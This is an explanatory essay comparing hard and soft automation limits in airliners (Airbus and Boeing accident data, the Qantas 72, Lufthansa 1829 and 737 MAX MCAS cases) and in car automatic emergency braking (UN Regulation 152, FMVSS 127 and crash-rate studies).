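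### Six accidents to three

Young and colleagues also tried to compare the two philosophies by counting hull losses, meaning aircraft destroyed or damaged beyond economic repair, among modern Airbus and Boeing types over about 20 years. They classed an accident as automation-related if a mismatch between what the people and the automation were doing directly caused it. Six Airbus accidents and three Boeing accidents met this test. The other hull losses included six Airbus and ten Boeing aircraft.

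They call the analysis coarse and acknowledge that it does not control for the number of aircraft of each type. It does not control for range either, which matters because short-range aircraft make more flights and most accidents happen around take-off and landing. Without the number of flights, the count cannot show which manufacturer had the higher accident rate. The numbers are also tiny. If you toss nine fair coins, at least six will land the same way about half the time.

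A more serious problem is that none of the three Boeings had soft protection. Two were 757s and one was a 767, both older designs with conventional controls. The count also covered the 777, which had no hull losses. Five of the six Airbus accidents happened before Boeing delivered its first 777, so only Bilbao dates from the period when both kinds of aircraft were flying. Niedermeier and Lambregts list about 6,300 Airbus fly-by-wire airliners delivered by around 2012, against about 1,000 from Boeing, so one Airbus loss and no Boeing losses is roughly what we would expect if the two were equally safe.

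The classification is also open to dispute. Young and colleagues attribute the Habsheim crash to a computer that misread the pilot's intentions and throttled back the engines, whereas the official inquiry blamed the way the crew flew the aircraft. The Airbus crashes at Bangalore, Strasbourg and Toulouse involved autopilot or engine modes, and the descriptions do not suggest that a hard limit stopped the pilots from doing what was needed. A hard limit did stop the pilots at Bilbao, where nobody died. At Warsaw, a different kind of limit, the lock-out on reverse thrust, contributed to two deaths.

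Two Boeing 757s crashed in 1996 after faulty instruments confused their crews. Young and colleagues class only one as automation-related, because the confusion involved the autopilot. Including the other would change the count from six Airbus accidents and three Boeing ones to six and four. Counting deaths instead would reverse the result, since 191 people died in the six Airbus accidents and 478 in the three Boeing ones. Death counts are no better a way to compare hard and soft limits, but the reversal shows how much the result depends on what is counted.

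### Loss of control by aircraft generation

Loss of control in flight has caused more fatal airliner accidents over the past 20 years than anything else, and envelope protection is mainly meant to prevent it. The newest figures come from Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), which covers Western-built jets with more than 40 seats and a few others, and sorts them into four generations. The third, from 1980, has electronic displays and computerised navigation, and the fourth, from 1988, has fly-by-wire controls with envelope protection. Airbus reports that the fourth generation's rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is 91% lower than the third's.

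That comparison covers each generation's whole history, so the third generation's average includes the 1980s. Rates for the ten years to 2025 are fairer:

| Accidents per million flights, ten-year average | Third generation | Fourth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal, loss of control | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Fatal, all causes | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Hull losses, all causes | 0.44 | 0.10 |

Luck is unlikely to explain why fourth-generation aircraft had no fatal loss-of-control accidents over the decade. They made about 21 million flights in 2025 alone, so 100 million for the decade is a cautious guess. At the third generation's rate, that many flights would have produced about six such accidents.

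The figures for all causes matter because accidents that a protection system helps to cause may not count as loss of control. Airbus's definition excludes cases due primarily to a system failure, which have their own category, and hard landings like the one at Bilbao count as abnormal runway contact. The fourth generation still does much better when all accidents are counted. Some of its advantage in hull losses may come from its aircraft being newer, since an insurer or airline will write off an old aircraft after damage that would be worth repairing on a new one.

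The generations differ in more than envelope protection. Airbus also credits regulation, training and safety culture, and newer aircraft may go to airlines that are better at all three. Airbus also has an interest in the result. But a narrower comparison gives a similar result. Niedermeier and Lambregts cite a count of 27 stall accidents between 1993 and 2008, with 848 deaths, none of them in fly-by-wire aircraft. Two fly-by-wire airliners stalled and crashed soon afterwards, Air France 447 and an A320 off the French coast near Perpignan, but sensor faults had disabled the protection in both.

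None of this evidence can show whether hard limits are safer than soft ones. Airbus's fourth-generation category includes its own aircraft, the Boeing 777 and 787, Embraer's E-Jets, China's C919 and the Sukhoi Superjet. Its third-generation category includes the 737 MAX, a recent aircraft based on an older design. In the past decade, no fourth-generation aircraft, with hard or soft limits, had a fatal loss-of-control accident.

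Even that tie is weak evidence about Boeing. Airbus aircraft made 79% of the generation's flights in 2025, and Boeing shared the rest with the other manufacturers. If the proportions were similar throughout the decade, the third generation's accident rate would have produced only one or two fatal loss-of-control accidents across all non-Airbus flights, so Boeing's zero could easily be luck.

The figures also leave out the 787 that crashed shortly after take-off in June 2025, killing 260 people, because investigators had not established the cause when Airbus published. Airbus describes the crash as a loss of engine thrust, so it may never count as a loss of control. IATA, the airline trade association, which does not build aircraft, recorded no loss-of-control accidents in 2025, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*. But IATA's total also covers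 older aircraft, and one good year is poor evidence for any particular technology.

### Incident reports, surveys and simulators

Incidents are far more common than crashes, so they might reveal a difference that accident rates cannot. Brennan and Li drew a sample from NASA's database of confidential reports by aircrew and analysed 178 of them, 89 for each manufacturer. The main problem was automation in 61 of the Airbus reports and 45 of the Boeing ones, a difference unlikely to arise by chance. It was mechanical in 16 Airbus reports and 30 Boeing ones. Brennan and Li found no evidence that either design philosophy was a significant factor.

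The difference in automation problems is smaller than it looks, because the manufacturer accounted for only about 1.5% of the variation in the type of problem. The sample also has the same number of reports for each manufacturer, so the more Boeing reports concern mechanical problems, the fewer can concern automation. The reports are voluntary, and "automation" covers much more than flight limits. The sample can't show how often either manufacturer's aircraft have problems.

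Surveys are not much more help. In the 1995 survey, only Airbus pilots favoured hard limits, but pilots of the three manufacturers' aircraft did not differ on the broader question of design philosophy. In the 2009 study, pilots said that Boeing "keeps the pilot in the picture" while Airbus "tries to remove" the pilot. Brennan and Li summarise both studies without giving the number of pilots in either, and they note a lack of research comparing the two philosophies.

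Niedermeier and Lambregts review simulator experiments on whether pilots fly better when the aircraft tends to return to a chosen speed, as a Boeing does, or to hold its path, as an Airbus does. The comparison is relevant to soft limits because the 777's low-speed force builds on the tendency to return to a chosen speed. They do not say how many pilots took part in these experiments either.

- Mooij (1985) found a small advantage in controlling the flight path without the tendency to return to a speed.
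- Field (1994) found no clear preference among pilots flying approaches and landings. Without that tendency their workload may have been lower, but they controlled airspeed less well.
- Gautrey (1998) found that pilots came to prefer flying without it as they got used to it, though some said that trimming for a speed kept them involved.

Field's result gives some support to Boeing, because poor airspeed control is how an aircraft gets close to a stall. But these experiments compared ways of controlling pitch and did not test whether pilots should be able to push through a limit.

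In a 2010 study by the German aerospace centre DLR, pilots flew an approach by hand in an A330 simulator and met the turbulent wake of another aircraft. Many made its effect worse with strong, abrupt stick movements, although the experimenters had told them that a wake encounter might occur. This was most noticeable among pilots with little experience of fly-by-wire aircraft. The result is a reason to doubt that how hard a startled pilot pushes the controls is a good guide to whether the aircraft should do what the pilot commands.

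## When a false sensor reading takes control of the aircraft

At Bilbao, the computers applied a wrong formula to correct sensor readings. More often, the logic works as designed but the data are false. If a sensor reads too high an angle of attack, the computers push the nose down to prevent a stall that is not happening. This puts a safely flying aircraft into a descent, and the pilots have to work out that the protection itself is causing it. Patriot's false missile track in 2003 was a failure of the same general kind.

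### How three sensors check one another

Airbus fits three angle-of-attack sensors, each a small vane on the fuselage that lines up with the airflow. Every flight control computer receives all three values and can discard one that differs from the other two. With only two sensors, a computer could detect a disagreement but not identify which sensor was wrong.

Suppose an aircraft has three sensors, each with a probability p of being wrong, and that they fail independently. The chance that at least two are wrong is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 3p² when p is small. If p is one in 10,000, that is about three in 100 million. But sensors on the same aircraft fly through the same weather and get the same maintenance. If a shared cause such as ice has a one in a million chance of making two sensors wrong together, that is more than 30 times as likely as two independent failures. These numbers are invented,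 but they show why shared causes are a greater concern than independent failures that happen to coincide.

How the computers combine the values they accept also matters. For angle of attack, the A330 averaged sensors 1 and 2 and used sensor 3 only as a check, whereas for airspeed it takes the middle reading. Sensors 1 and 2 are on opposite sides of the nose, while sensor 3 is just below sensor 2, so averaging the first two probably cancels some of the error when air meets the aircraft slightly sideways.

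### Qantas 72: a check with a gap in it

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas A330 with 315 people aboard was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending bursts of wrong values. Australia's accident investigator, the ATSB, found that the unit sometimes labelled the value of one quantity as another. The unit marked most of the false air data as valid. The recorded angle of attack once jumped from 2.1 degrees to 50.6 and back over three one-second samples.

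If sensor 1 or 2 differed sharply from the other two, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds, so a single short spike did no harm. But if another spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ran out, the computers averaged it with the other sensor's reading. The average of 50.6 and 2.1 degrees is about 26, and an A330 normally flies at between 1 and 10, so the protection lowered the nose. Taking the middle of the three readings, 50.6, 2.1 and 2.1, would have given 2.1 and removed the spike.

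The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain immediately pulled back on the stick, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It lost 690 feet in 23 seconds. The drop threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling and injured 119 people, 12 of them seriously. Less than three minutes later the nose dropped again, less violently, and the stick had no effect for about two seconds.

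After the second drop, faults in several flight computers put the aircraft into alternate law, in which the angle-of-attack protection does not operate. That removed the cause of both drops, but the crew could not have known this. False stall and overspeed warnings continued until the aircraft landed at Learmonth. Technicians on the ground noticed that the fault messages all involved one data unit, but they recommended only switching off a flight control computer, which did not stop the warnings.

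The ATSB counted three cases of this data fault in 128 million hours of operation, and this was the only upset in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. That rate was within certification limits, and the ATSB thought a worse outcome very unlikely. Design reviews, simulations and tests in the early 1990s had all missed the flaw because nobody had fully considered repeated spikes. Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm. An override button would probably have done little for the passengers, since two seconds is too short to diagnose a fault and press the button.

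### Lufthansa 1829: two wrong sensors against one right one

On 5 November 2014 a Lufthansa A321 took off from Bilbao with 109 people aboard. As it climbed through about 19,500 feet, at −35°C, sensors 1 and 2 froze in place. They kept reporting an angle of about 4.5 degrees, according to the *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau.

The frozen reading was an ordinary angle for a climb, but the protection's threshold falls as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound. By Mach 0.675 the threshold had fallen to 4.2 degrees, 0.3 degrees below the frozen reading. While the autopilot is on, the protection activates only when the reading is a further degree above the threshold. When the co-pilot saw odd speed indications and disconnected the autopilot to fly by hand, the protection activated at once and lowered the nose.

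He pulled the stick back as far as three-quarters of its travel, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. After about 45 seconds the captain took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off near 27,000 feet. Meanwhile the computers had compared the three sensors and rejected number 3, the only one that was working.

The captain could hold level flight only by keeping the stick more than halfway back. The stick now commanded an angle of attack, and the aircraft would stop pitching down only when that angle matched the measured one. The maximum angle a pilot can command falls as speed rises, as the threshold does. At a high enough Mach number, that maximum would drop below the frozen reading, and Airbus later warned crews that even full back stick might not stop the descent.

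The crew searched their emergency handbook and found no procedure that fitted the problem. They reset two other computers, which didn't help. They then exchanged text messages with Lufthansa's technicians, who first suggested switching off data unit 3, the one attached to the good sensor. That didn't help either. The technicians then looked at the readings, guessed that sensors 1 and 2 had frozen, and suggested switching off unit 2. The computers had already rejected unit 3, so when the crew switched off unit 2, only one source was left and there was nothing to compare it with. The computers changed to alternate law, which switched off the protection, and the aircraft flew normally about 55 minutes after the nose first dropped.

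A month later Airbus issued an emergency procedure for crews to switch off two of the three data units, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made the procedure compulsory from the next flight. The US Department of Transportation later replaced the American version of that order with a rule requiring airlines to change certain angle-of-attack sensors.

The same two sensors had also frozen on the A320 that crashed near Perpignan in 2008. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, water from a rinsing three days earlier had frozen inside them. They stuck at a low angle, so the protection did not activate when the crew slowed the aircraft to test it, and the aircraft stalled. The same fault can therefore cause either a false intervention or a missed one, depending on the angle at which the sensors freeze.

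### Nagoya: pushing against the autopilot

Automation can also work from a false premise when every sensor is right. At Nagoya in 1994, the autopilot was in a mode that made the aircraft climb away while the crew tried to land. The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R* puts the accidental change to this mode at about 1,000 feet. Thrust increased and the A300 rose above its approach path, so the co-pilot pushed the control column forward.

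The column moves the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tail. The autopilot, once engaged, moved the whole horizontal stabiliser in front of them towards nose-up. The stabiliser is much larger than the elevators, so a pilot who keeps pushing against it will eventually be unable to hold the nose down. According to RVS's *The A300 Crash in Nagoya*, the captain noticed the mode and repeatedly told the co-pilot to disconnect the autopilot, as the manual required, but it stayed on for another 40 seconds. When the pilots stopped pushing, little counteracted the stabiliser and the nose went up.

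The Japanese inquiry blamed the design of the flight control system as well as the crew and their training, FlightGlobal reported. Most people would push on the controls, and on many aircraft a hard push disconnects the autopilot. In 1993 Airbus had offered a modification that would have let a hard push disconnect the A300's autopilot in this mode, but China Airlines had not yet installed it.

### MCAS and the 737 MAX

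Both 737 MAX crashes involved aircraft built by Boeing, a manufacturer that prefers to leave authority with the pilot. Certification rules require the control column to become harder to pull as an aircraft nears a stall, but the MAX's larger engines made its nose too easy to raise at that point. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a program that moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. Albright (2019), a pilot who writes about flight safety, says MCAS let Boeing avoid a new type certificate and extra pilot training.

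MCAS worked as follows:

1. With the autopilot off and the flaps in, it checked the angle of attack. The MAX has two sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight.
2. If the reading was too high, it turned the stabiliser nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds.
3. The pilots could stop it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high five seconds after they let go, MCAS started again.
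4. To stop it for good, they had to flip two cut-out switches on the centre console and then trim with a hand-turned wheel.

A sensor stuck at a high reading triggered MCAS again and again, and each nose-down movement added to the last unless the pilots trimmed all the way back. On earlier 737s, pilots could stop the electric trim from moving nose-down by pulling back on the column. Boeing had MCAS bypass this feature because a pilot near a real stall would also be pulling back.

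Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Indonesia's final report lists 89 findings and no single cause, according to Bellamy (2019). The findings include poor reporting and training, weak oversight of the design, and a misaligned sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. A different crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they used the cut-out switches and landed safely, but they did not report the problem fully.

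The next crew stopped MCAS more than 20 times with the trim switches but never used the cut-out switches. They were also dealing with a false stall warning, which shook the column from lift-off, and with speed and altitude displays that disagreed between the two pilots. AVweb's *Lion Air* describes the crew as overwhelmed by alerts. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and react within seconds, but its manuals did not explain MCAS. The aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off, according to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019).

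Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. By then Boeing and the FAA had told airlines how to respond, and the crew used the cut-out switches. But the aircraft was flying so fast that air loads made the hand-turned wheel too stiff to move. The crew switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Albright worries that blaming the design will obscure the need for better pilot training. He has a point, since the Indonesian report also found serious faults in how the Lion Air crew worked together. But of the three crews that faced this failure, only one landed, and it had an extra pilot to help. The Ethiopian crew began the right procedure and still could not regain control. Training could have improved their chances, but it's hard to believe it would have been enough.

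### JetBlue 1230 and the recall of 6,000 aircraft

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB text reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent index. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four or five seconds. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* says the drop probably happened as control switched between the two computers that move the elevators and ailerons.

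Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory, changing a stored number without damaging the hardware. EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, because in the worst case the elevators could move violently enough to overstress the airframe. The problem potentially affected about 6,000 aircraft, and Airbus (2025) said on 1 December that fewer than 100 still needed the work.

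The fix was mostly to go back to an earlier version of the software. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* reports that the suspect version was designed to protect against loss of control in flight. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, on the System Safety mailing list, an engineer guesses that a new function in that version stored critical data without the usual safeguards. One such safeguard is to keep three copies of a number so that two good copies can correct a bad one, as with sensors.

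The solar explanation looks doubtful. *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, notes that there was no solar particle storm that day and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely. It also says the ATSB thought a bit flip extremely unlikely on Qantas 72, but the ATSB's own report says there was too little evidence to decide. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, the plaintiffs dispute the radiation theory altogether.

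Officials have been more cautious than Airbus was about the cause. In July 2026 EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order. It kept the ban on the suspect version but allowed the earlier version and approved newer ones. It still called the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor" and did not mention radiation. The NTSB, whose investigation is open, likewise describes a concern about software design as a possible factor. Whatever triggered the pitch-down, the pilots played no part in ending it because another automatic system did so first.

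### Ways back to human control

These cases involve four ways for a crew to take authority back.

| Way back | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A switch | The 737's cut-out switches, or an autopilot disconnect button | Takes effect at once | The crew must realise which system is at fault |
| Added force | The 777's controls, or the column on earlier 737s | Needs no diagnosis | Fails if the machine moves a more powerful surface, and works equally well for a pilot who is mistaken |
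| A procedure | The MAX checklist for a runaway stabiliser | Can deal with side effects of switching a system off | Takes time, and assumes the crew recognise the fault |
| Removing the data source | Switching off air data units on Lufthansa 1829 | Works when the aircraft has no override control | The crew must know which data are false, or have a rule that makes this unnecessary |

The great advantage of force as an override is that a startled pilot will usually try it first. At Nagoya and on both MAX flights, the pilots pulled or pushed the right way, but the design gave their effort too little effect. A switch is a good second step if it leaves the pilots with controls they can move. After the Ethiopian crew used theirs, they could trim only with the hand wheel, which they could not move.

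Removing the data source suits a crew with plenty of height. The Lufthansa crew could spend 55 minutes finding the answer because the captain had stopped the descent and could hold the aircraft level. A crew that had just taken off would not have that much time. Airbus's later procedure is much better than what the Lufthansa crew had, because switching off any two units disables the protection without the crew having to identify the bad sensors. But it leaves them without stall protection for the rest of the flight, which would be dangerous if they had mistaken a real approach to a stall for a sensor fault.

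### What regulators required after the MAX

Airlines around the world stopped flying the MAX in March 2019. That October, Boeing said its software changes would prevent the conditions of the Lion Air accident "from ever happening again", as Arkansas Online (2019) reported. The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020, after requiring three main changes to MCAS:

- MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, it switches off for the rest of the flight.
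- It activates only once for each time the angle of attack becomes too high, so a stuck sensor cannot set off a repeating cycle.
- It can never move the stabiliser so far that the pilots cannot hold the nose up with the column alone.

The FAA also required revised emergency procedures, changes to the stabiliser's wiring and a working alert for when the sensors disagree. Pilots had to train in a simulator, although Boeing had originally marketed the MAX as not requiring simulator training.

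The third change matters most for authority because it restores the pilot's ability to override MCAS by pulling back on the control column, even if both sensors are wrong in the same way. The first makes a false intervention much less likely, but comparing two sensors doesn't reveal which is right, so MCAS has to switch off whenever they disagree. Losing MCAS matters little on the MAX, which needs it only in rare conditions. On an Airbus, the same policy would more often remove stall protection that the crew rely on.

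European regulators wanted a third source of angle-of-attack data on the MAX. A December 2022 US law requires one, along with a way to silence a false stall warning. Airlines have three years after the largest model, the MAX 10, is certified to refit aircraft already flying. The third source is to be a value computed from other flight data. Ice could freeze a third vane along with the first two, but it would not affect the computed value in the same way.

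## Emergency braking and ground-collision avoidance: intervening at the last moment

On both MAX flights, the automation counteracted what the pilots were doing. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), by contrast, usually intervenes when a driver is not responding to a danger ahead. It is hard to make the car brake early enough to avoid a collision without interrupting drivers who have the situation under control.

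### From sensor to brake

A computer uses data from a forward-facing radar, a camera or both to detect objects ahead and track each one, estimating its distance and speed. It also has to distinguish hazards, such as a stationary car in the lane, from harmless objects, such as a metal plate in the road. The plate's radar echo can look much like the car's.

The computer then predicts whether the car will hit the object, usually by calculating the time to collision, which is the distance to the object divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 60 km/h is three seconds from a stationary car 50 metres ahead. UN Regulation 152, the international standard for AEB in cars and vans, uses this definition, and the Australian Department of Infrastructure's draft *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026) reproduces the regulation in full.

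The calculated time to collision is correct only if nobody changes speed or direction. Drivers constantly do both, for instance when they close in on a lorry before pulling out to overtake, so a short time to collision does not by itself mean that anyone is in danger.

The emergency braking system Mercedes-Benz sold in 2009 acted in stages that are still typical. It warned the driver about 2.6 seconds before the predicted impact. If the driver did nothing, it applied about 40% of full braking at 1.6 seconds and full braking at 0.6 seconds.

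Regulation 152 leaves most of this timing to the manufacturer. It defines emergency braking as a demand for at least 5 m/s² of deceleration, a little over half of what good tyres can deliver on a dry road. When a car is approaching the one ahead too fast for braking to prevent a collision, the warning must come at least 0.8 seconds before the emergency braking, unless the system could not have foreseen the collision in time. A surprised driver often needs a second or more to reach the brake pedal, so a warning this late mainly helps someone who is already partly aware of the problem.

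### The last moment to brake and the last moment to swerve

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. Dividing that distance by v gives v/(2a), the time to collision at which braking must start. This time increases in proportion to speed, so a faster car must start braking earlier.

Unlike braking time, the time a car needs to swerve does not depend on its forward speed. Moving sideways by a distance w with sideways acceleration b takes a time of √(2w/b). A hard swerve at 6 m/s² therefore moves the car two metres sideways in about 0.8 seconds, whether it is travelling at 60 or 100 km/h.

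| Approaching a stationary car | From 60 km/h | From 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Last moment to brake, at 9 m/s² | 0.93 seconds, 15 metres away | 1.54 seconds, 43 metres away |
| Last moment to swerve two metres, at 6 m/s² | 0.82 seconds, 14 metres away | 0.82 seconds, 23 metres away |

Real brakes and steering take time to reach full effect. In a simulation that US carmakers submitted to their regulator, braking rose to its peak over about 0.3 seconds, which would make the last moment to brake roughly 0.15 seconds earlier. Steering is also delayed, so the comparison between braking and steering stays much the same.

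With these figures, a driver going faster than about 53 km/h must act earlier to avoid a collision by braking than by swerving. At 100 km/h, there is a period of about 0.7 seconds in which the driver can still steer around the obstacle but can no longer stop short of it. Suppose a driver at that speed has checked that the next lane is empty and plans to pull out one second before impact. That is a little late but would still avoid the collision. But a car built to prevent the collision by braking must start braking half a second before the driver turns the wheel, when nothing in the driver's behaviour shows this plan.

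Hard braking also makes swerving harder, because braking and turning draw on the same grip. If the tyres can provide 9 m/s² in total, braking at 8 leaves only about 4 for turning (√(9² − 8²)), while braking at 4 leaves about 8. This is a good argument for a stage of partial braking, which slows the car and leaves the driver most of the ability to steer. If we ignore the time brakes take to build up, Mercedes's stages would just about stop a car travelling at 60 km/h. A car travelling at 100 km/h would still hit the obstacle at about 60 km/h, though with nearly two-thirds of its energy gone.

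The risk that automatic braking will defeat a driver's planned swerve probably shouldn't be given too much weight, because swerving at 6 m/s² is much harder than most people ever turn and helps only if the next lane is empty. A driver who is looking at a phone has not planned a swerve at all. But the car cannot distinguish an attentive driver from a distracted one until the driver acts.

### How a driver cancels the braking

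Regulation 152 requires the car to let the driver interrupt both the warning and the braking with any positive action that shows awareness of the emergency, such as pressing the accelerator hard, steering or using the indicator. Manufacturers choose which actions count and give the testers a list. AEB of this kind is therefore soft protection, but the driver overrides it with a signal instead of the sustained push a Boeing 777 pilot needs.

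A driver who stamps on the accelerator may be overruling the car, or may have mistaken the accelerator for the brake. If it was a mistake, the override defeats the braking when the driver most needs it. Regulation 152 treats pressing the accelerator as a driver's override, but Japan has decided to let the car overrule that input in some cases. It will require new cars with automatic transmissions to limit acceleration towards an obstacle when the driver seems to have pressed the wrong pedal.

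Regulation 152 allows a manufacturer to fit an off switch for the emergency braking system, but the switch must take at least two deliberate actions to use and must not work above 10 km/h. The system comes back on each time the driver starts the car, and a warning light stays on while the system is off. The switch is useful to a driver who is about to go off-road, but not to one whose car starts braking for no reason on a motorway. That driver has to know that the accelerator or the steering wheel will stop the braking, and a driver who has never felt the system intervene is as poorly prepared as the A320 captain was over the Hudson.

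The US standard, FMVSS 127, bans any control whose only purpose is to switch AEB off, with an exception for law enforcement. A control with another purpose, such as a towing mode, may switch it off as a side effect. NHTSA (2024), the US road-safety regulator, rejected carmakers' request for an off switch like Europe's. Volkswagen had supplied data on more than 30,000 European cars that made over 12 million trips. Drivers switched AEB off on fewer than 0.005% of the trips, or about 600, and only 0.2% of the cars had it switched off more than ten times.

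NHTSA answered that American roads and driving habits differ from European ones. They do, but that is a weak reason to ignore data from 12 million trips. The data suggest that an off switch would reduce safety only slightly. They don't show that drivers are content with how the system brakes, because a driver who has one frightening false stop a year may never think to switch it off beforehand.

### Regulation 152 and FMVSS 127

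The two standards differ more in the speeds at which a car must avoid a collision than in what they say about switches.

| | UN Regulation 152 | US FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds at which AEB must work for a car ahead | 10 to 60 km/h | 10 to 145 km/h |
| Required result with a car ahead | No contact up to a closing speed of 42 km/h (40 fully loaded), and an impact at no more than 35 km/h from 60 | No contact, in tests at up to 100 km/h |
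| Pedestrians | Tests in daylight, with no contact up to 42 km/h (40 fully loaded) | Tests in daylight and darkness at up to 65 km/h, with no contact |
| Failed test runs | Two successes needed, with one repeat allowed | None allowed |
| False braking | Manufacturer must show that the design avoids it in listed scenarios | Two track tests |
| Dedicated off switch | Allowed, with conditions | Banned |

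A car that began braking at 9 m/s² about 0.6 seconds before impact would roughly meet the impact speeds required by Regulation 152 at every initial speed from 45 to 60 km/h. A manufacturer can therefore meet the standard with a car that waits until a swerve is hardly possible any more, and that reduces the damage at higher speeds without preventing the collision.

FMVSS 127 rules out that design. To stop from 80 km/h, a car must begin braking at least 1.2 seconds before impact, when an alert driver could still steer round the target. NHTSA notes that the standard does not specify when a car must brake, only that it must not touch the target, but at these speeds the no-contact rule nearly determines the timing.

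Toyota made this objection in its petition, arguing that the high test speeds force earlier braking and that no system can predict what the driver in front intends to do. Volkswagen made a similar point about pedestrians, who may change direction to save themselves after the car has begun to brake. Both companies asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h.

NHTSA refused to allow low-speed contact with pedestrians, estimating that it would lead each year to 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 moderate ones, three serious ones and one death. The petitioners had offered no data showing that the no-contact rule would increase false braking, and NHTSA knew of none. It assumed that the rate of false braking would stay the same as in existing cars. It acknowledged that dropping this assumption would reduce the estimated benefit, but thought this unlikely to matter much because the benefits were 17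 to 21 times the costs.

That margin is reassuring for the standard as a whole, but it gives less support to the no-contact rule, which has to be compared with the milder option of allowing low-speed contact. Allowing such contact reduced the pedestrian benefit by only 4.9%. A fairly small increase in false braking could therefore cancel the no-contact rule's advantage, and nobody has measured whether the rule would cause such an increase.

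The carmakers also doubted that they could meet the 1 September 2029 deadline. In 2024 NHTSA was optimistic, citing tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, in which cars approached a stationary target at 70 km/h. The share of cars that avoided the target on every run rose from 10% to 56% in one model year. In NHTSA's own tests, one car avoided contact in every scenario except some in which the car ahead braked, where it hit the target at about 5 km/h or less.

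In January 2025 the industry's main trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, challenged the standard in a federal appeals court. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, report that the court paused the case in February while the government reviewed the rule, but left the deadline in place.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed postponing the deadline for its automatic emergency braking rule from 2029 to September 2031. The title of its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is misleading, because the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts a final rule. The public has 60 days from publication to comment. The agency's administrator said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected", and early tests found that 2025 models still struggled at high speed and in poor light.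 NHTSA also asked for data on false braking, which it lacked in 2024. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a safety group that called the delay unnecessary and found it odd that the same department was speeding up approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking.

Most new cars in the United States already have AEB. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have kept a 2016 promise to fit it to at least 95% of their light vehicles. But the standard was low, and many current systems far exceed it. A system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both.

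### What automatic braking has done to crash rates

The best-known estimate comes from *Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning and Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems in Reducing Front-to-Rear Crash Rates*, by IIHS researcher Cicchino (2017). She compared rates of police-reported crashes from 2010 to 2014, per year of insurance cover, among cars of the same models with and without the equipment. Cars with only a warning ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often. Cars with a warning and automatic braking did so 50% less often, and their rate of such crashes with injuries was 56% lower.

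The gap between 27% and 50% is the most useful result for the question of authority because it reflects the difference between warning drivers and acting for them. The comparison is imperfect because different manufacturers supplied the two kinds of system. Buyers also chose whether to pay for them, and careful drivers may be more likely to buy a safety option. Still, differences between buyers would have to be very large to explain a 50% reduction.

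A much bigger study gives a similar figure for newer cars. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which US carmakers pool data with NHTSA, matched equipment records for about 98 million vehicles with police crash reports in *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025). AEB reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 46% in models from 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. By then most manufacturers were fitting AEB as standard, so the later figure was less affected by careful buyers choosing cars that had it.

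The results for pedestrians are weaker. *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* (Cicchino, 2022) found 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but no benefit in the dark without street lighting, on roads with limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning. PARTS found only 9% fewer frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. The American standard's tests in darkness are meant to address the lack of benefit on unlit roads at night.

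In the 2017 study, cars with automatic braking were also 20% more likely to be hit from behind. Some of those crashes followed correct braking, because a car that stops just in time for a real obstacle also surprises the driver behind. Each two-car rear-end crash has one car that strikes and one that is struck, so on average cars are struck as often as they strike. Halving the rate of striking and raising the rate of being struck by 20% therefore cuts a car's total involvement by about 15%. That is a clear gain, but much smaller than 50%, and it shifts some of the harm to the occupants of the car that braked. The added risk of being hit should shrink as more of the cars behind have AEB too.

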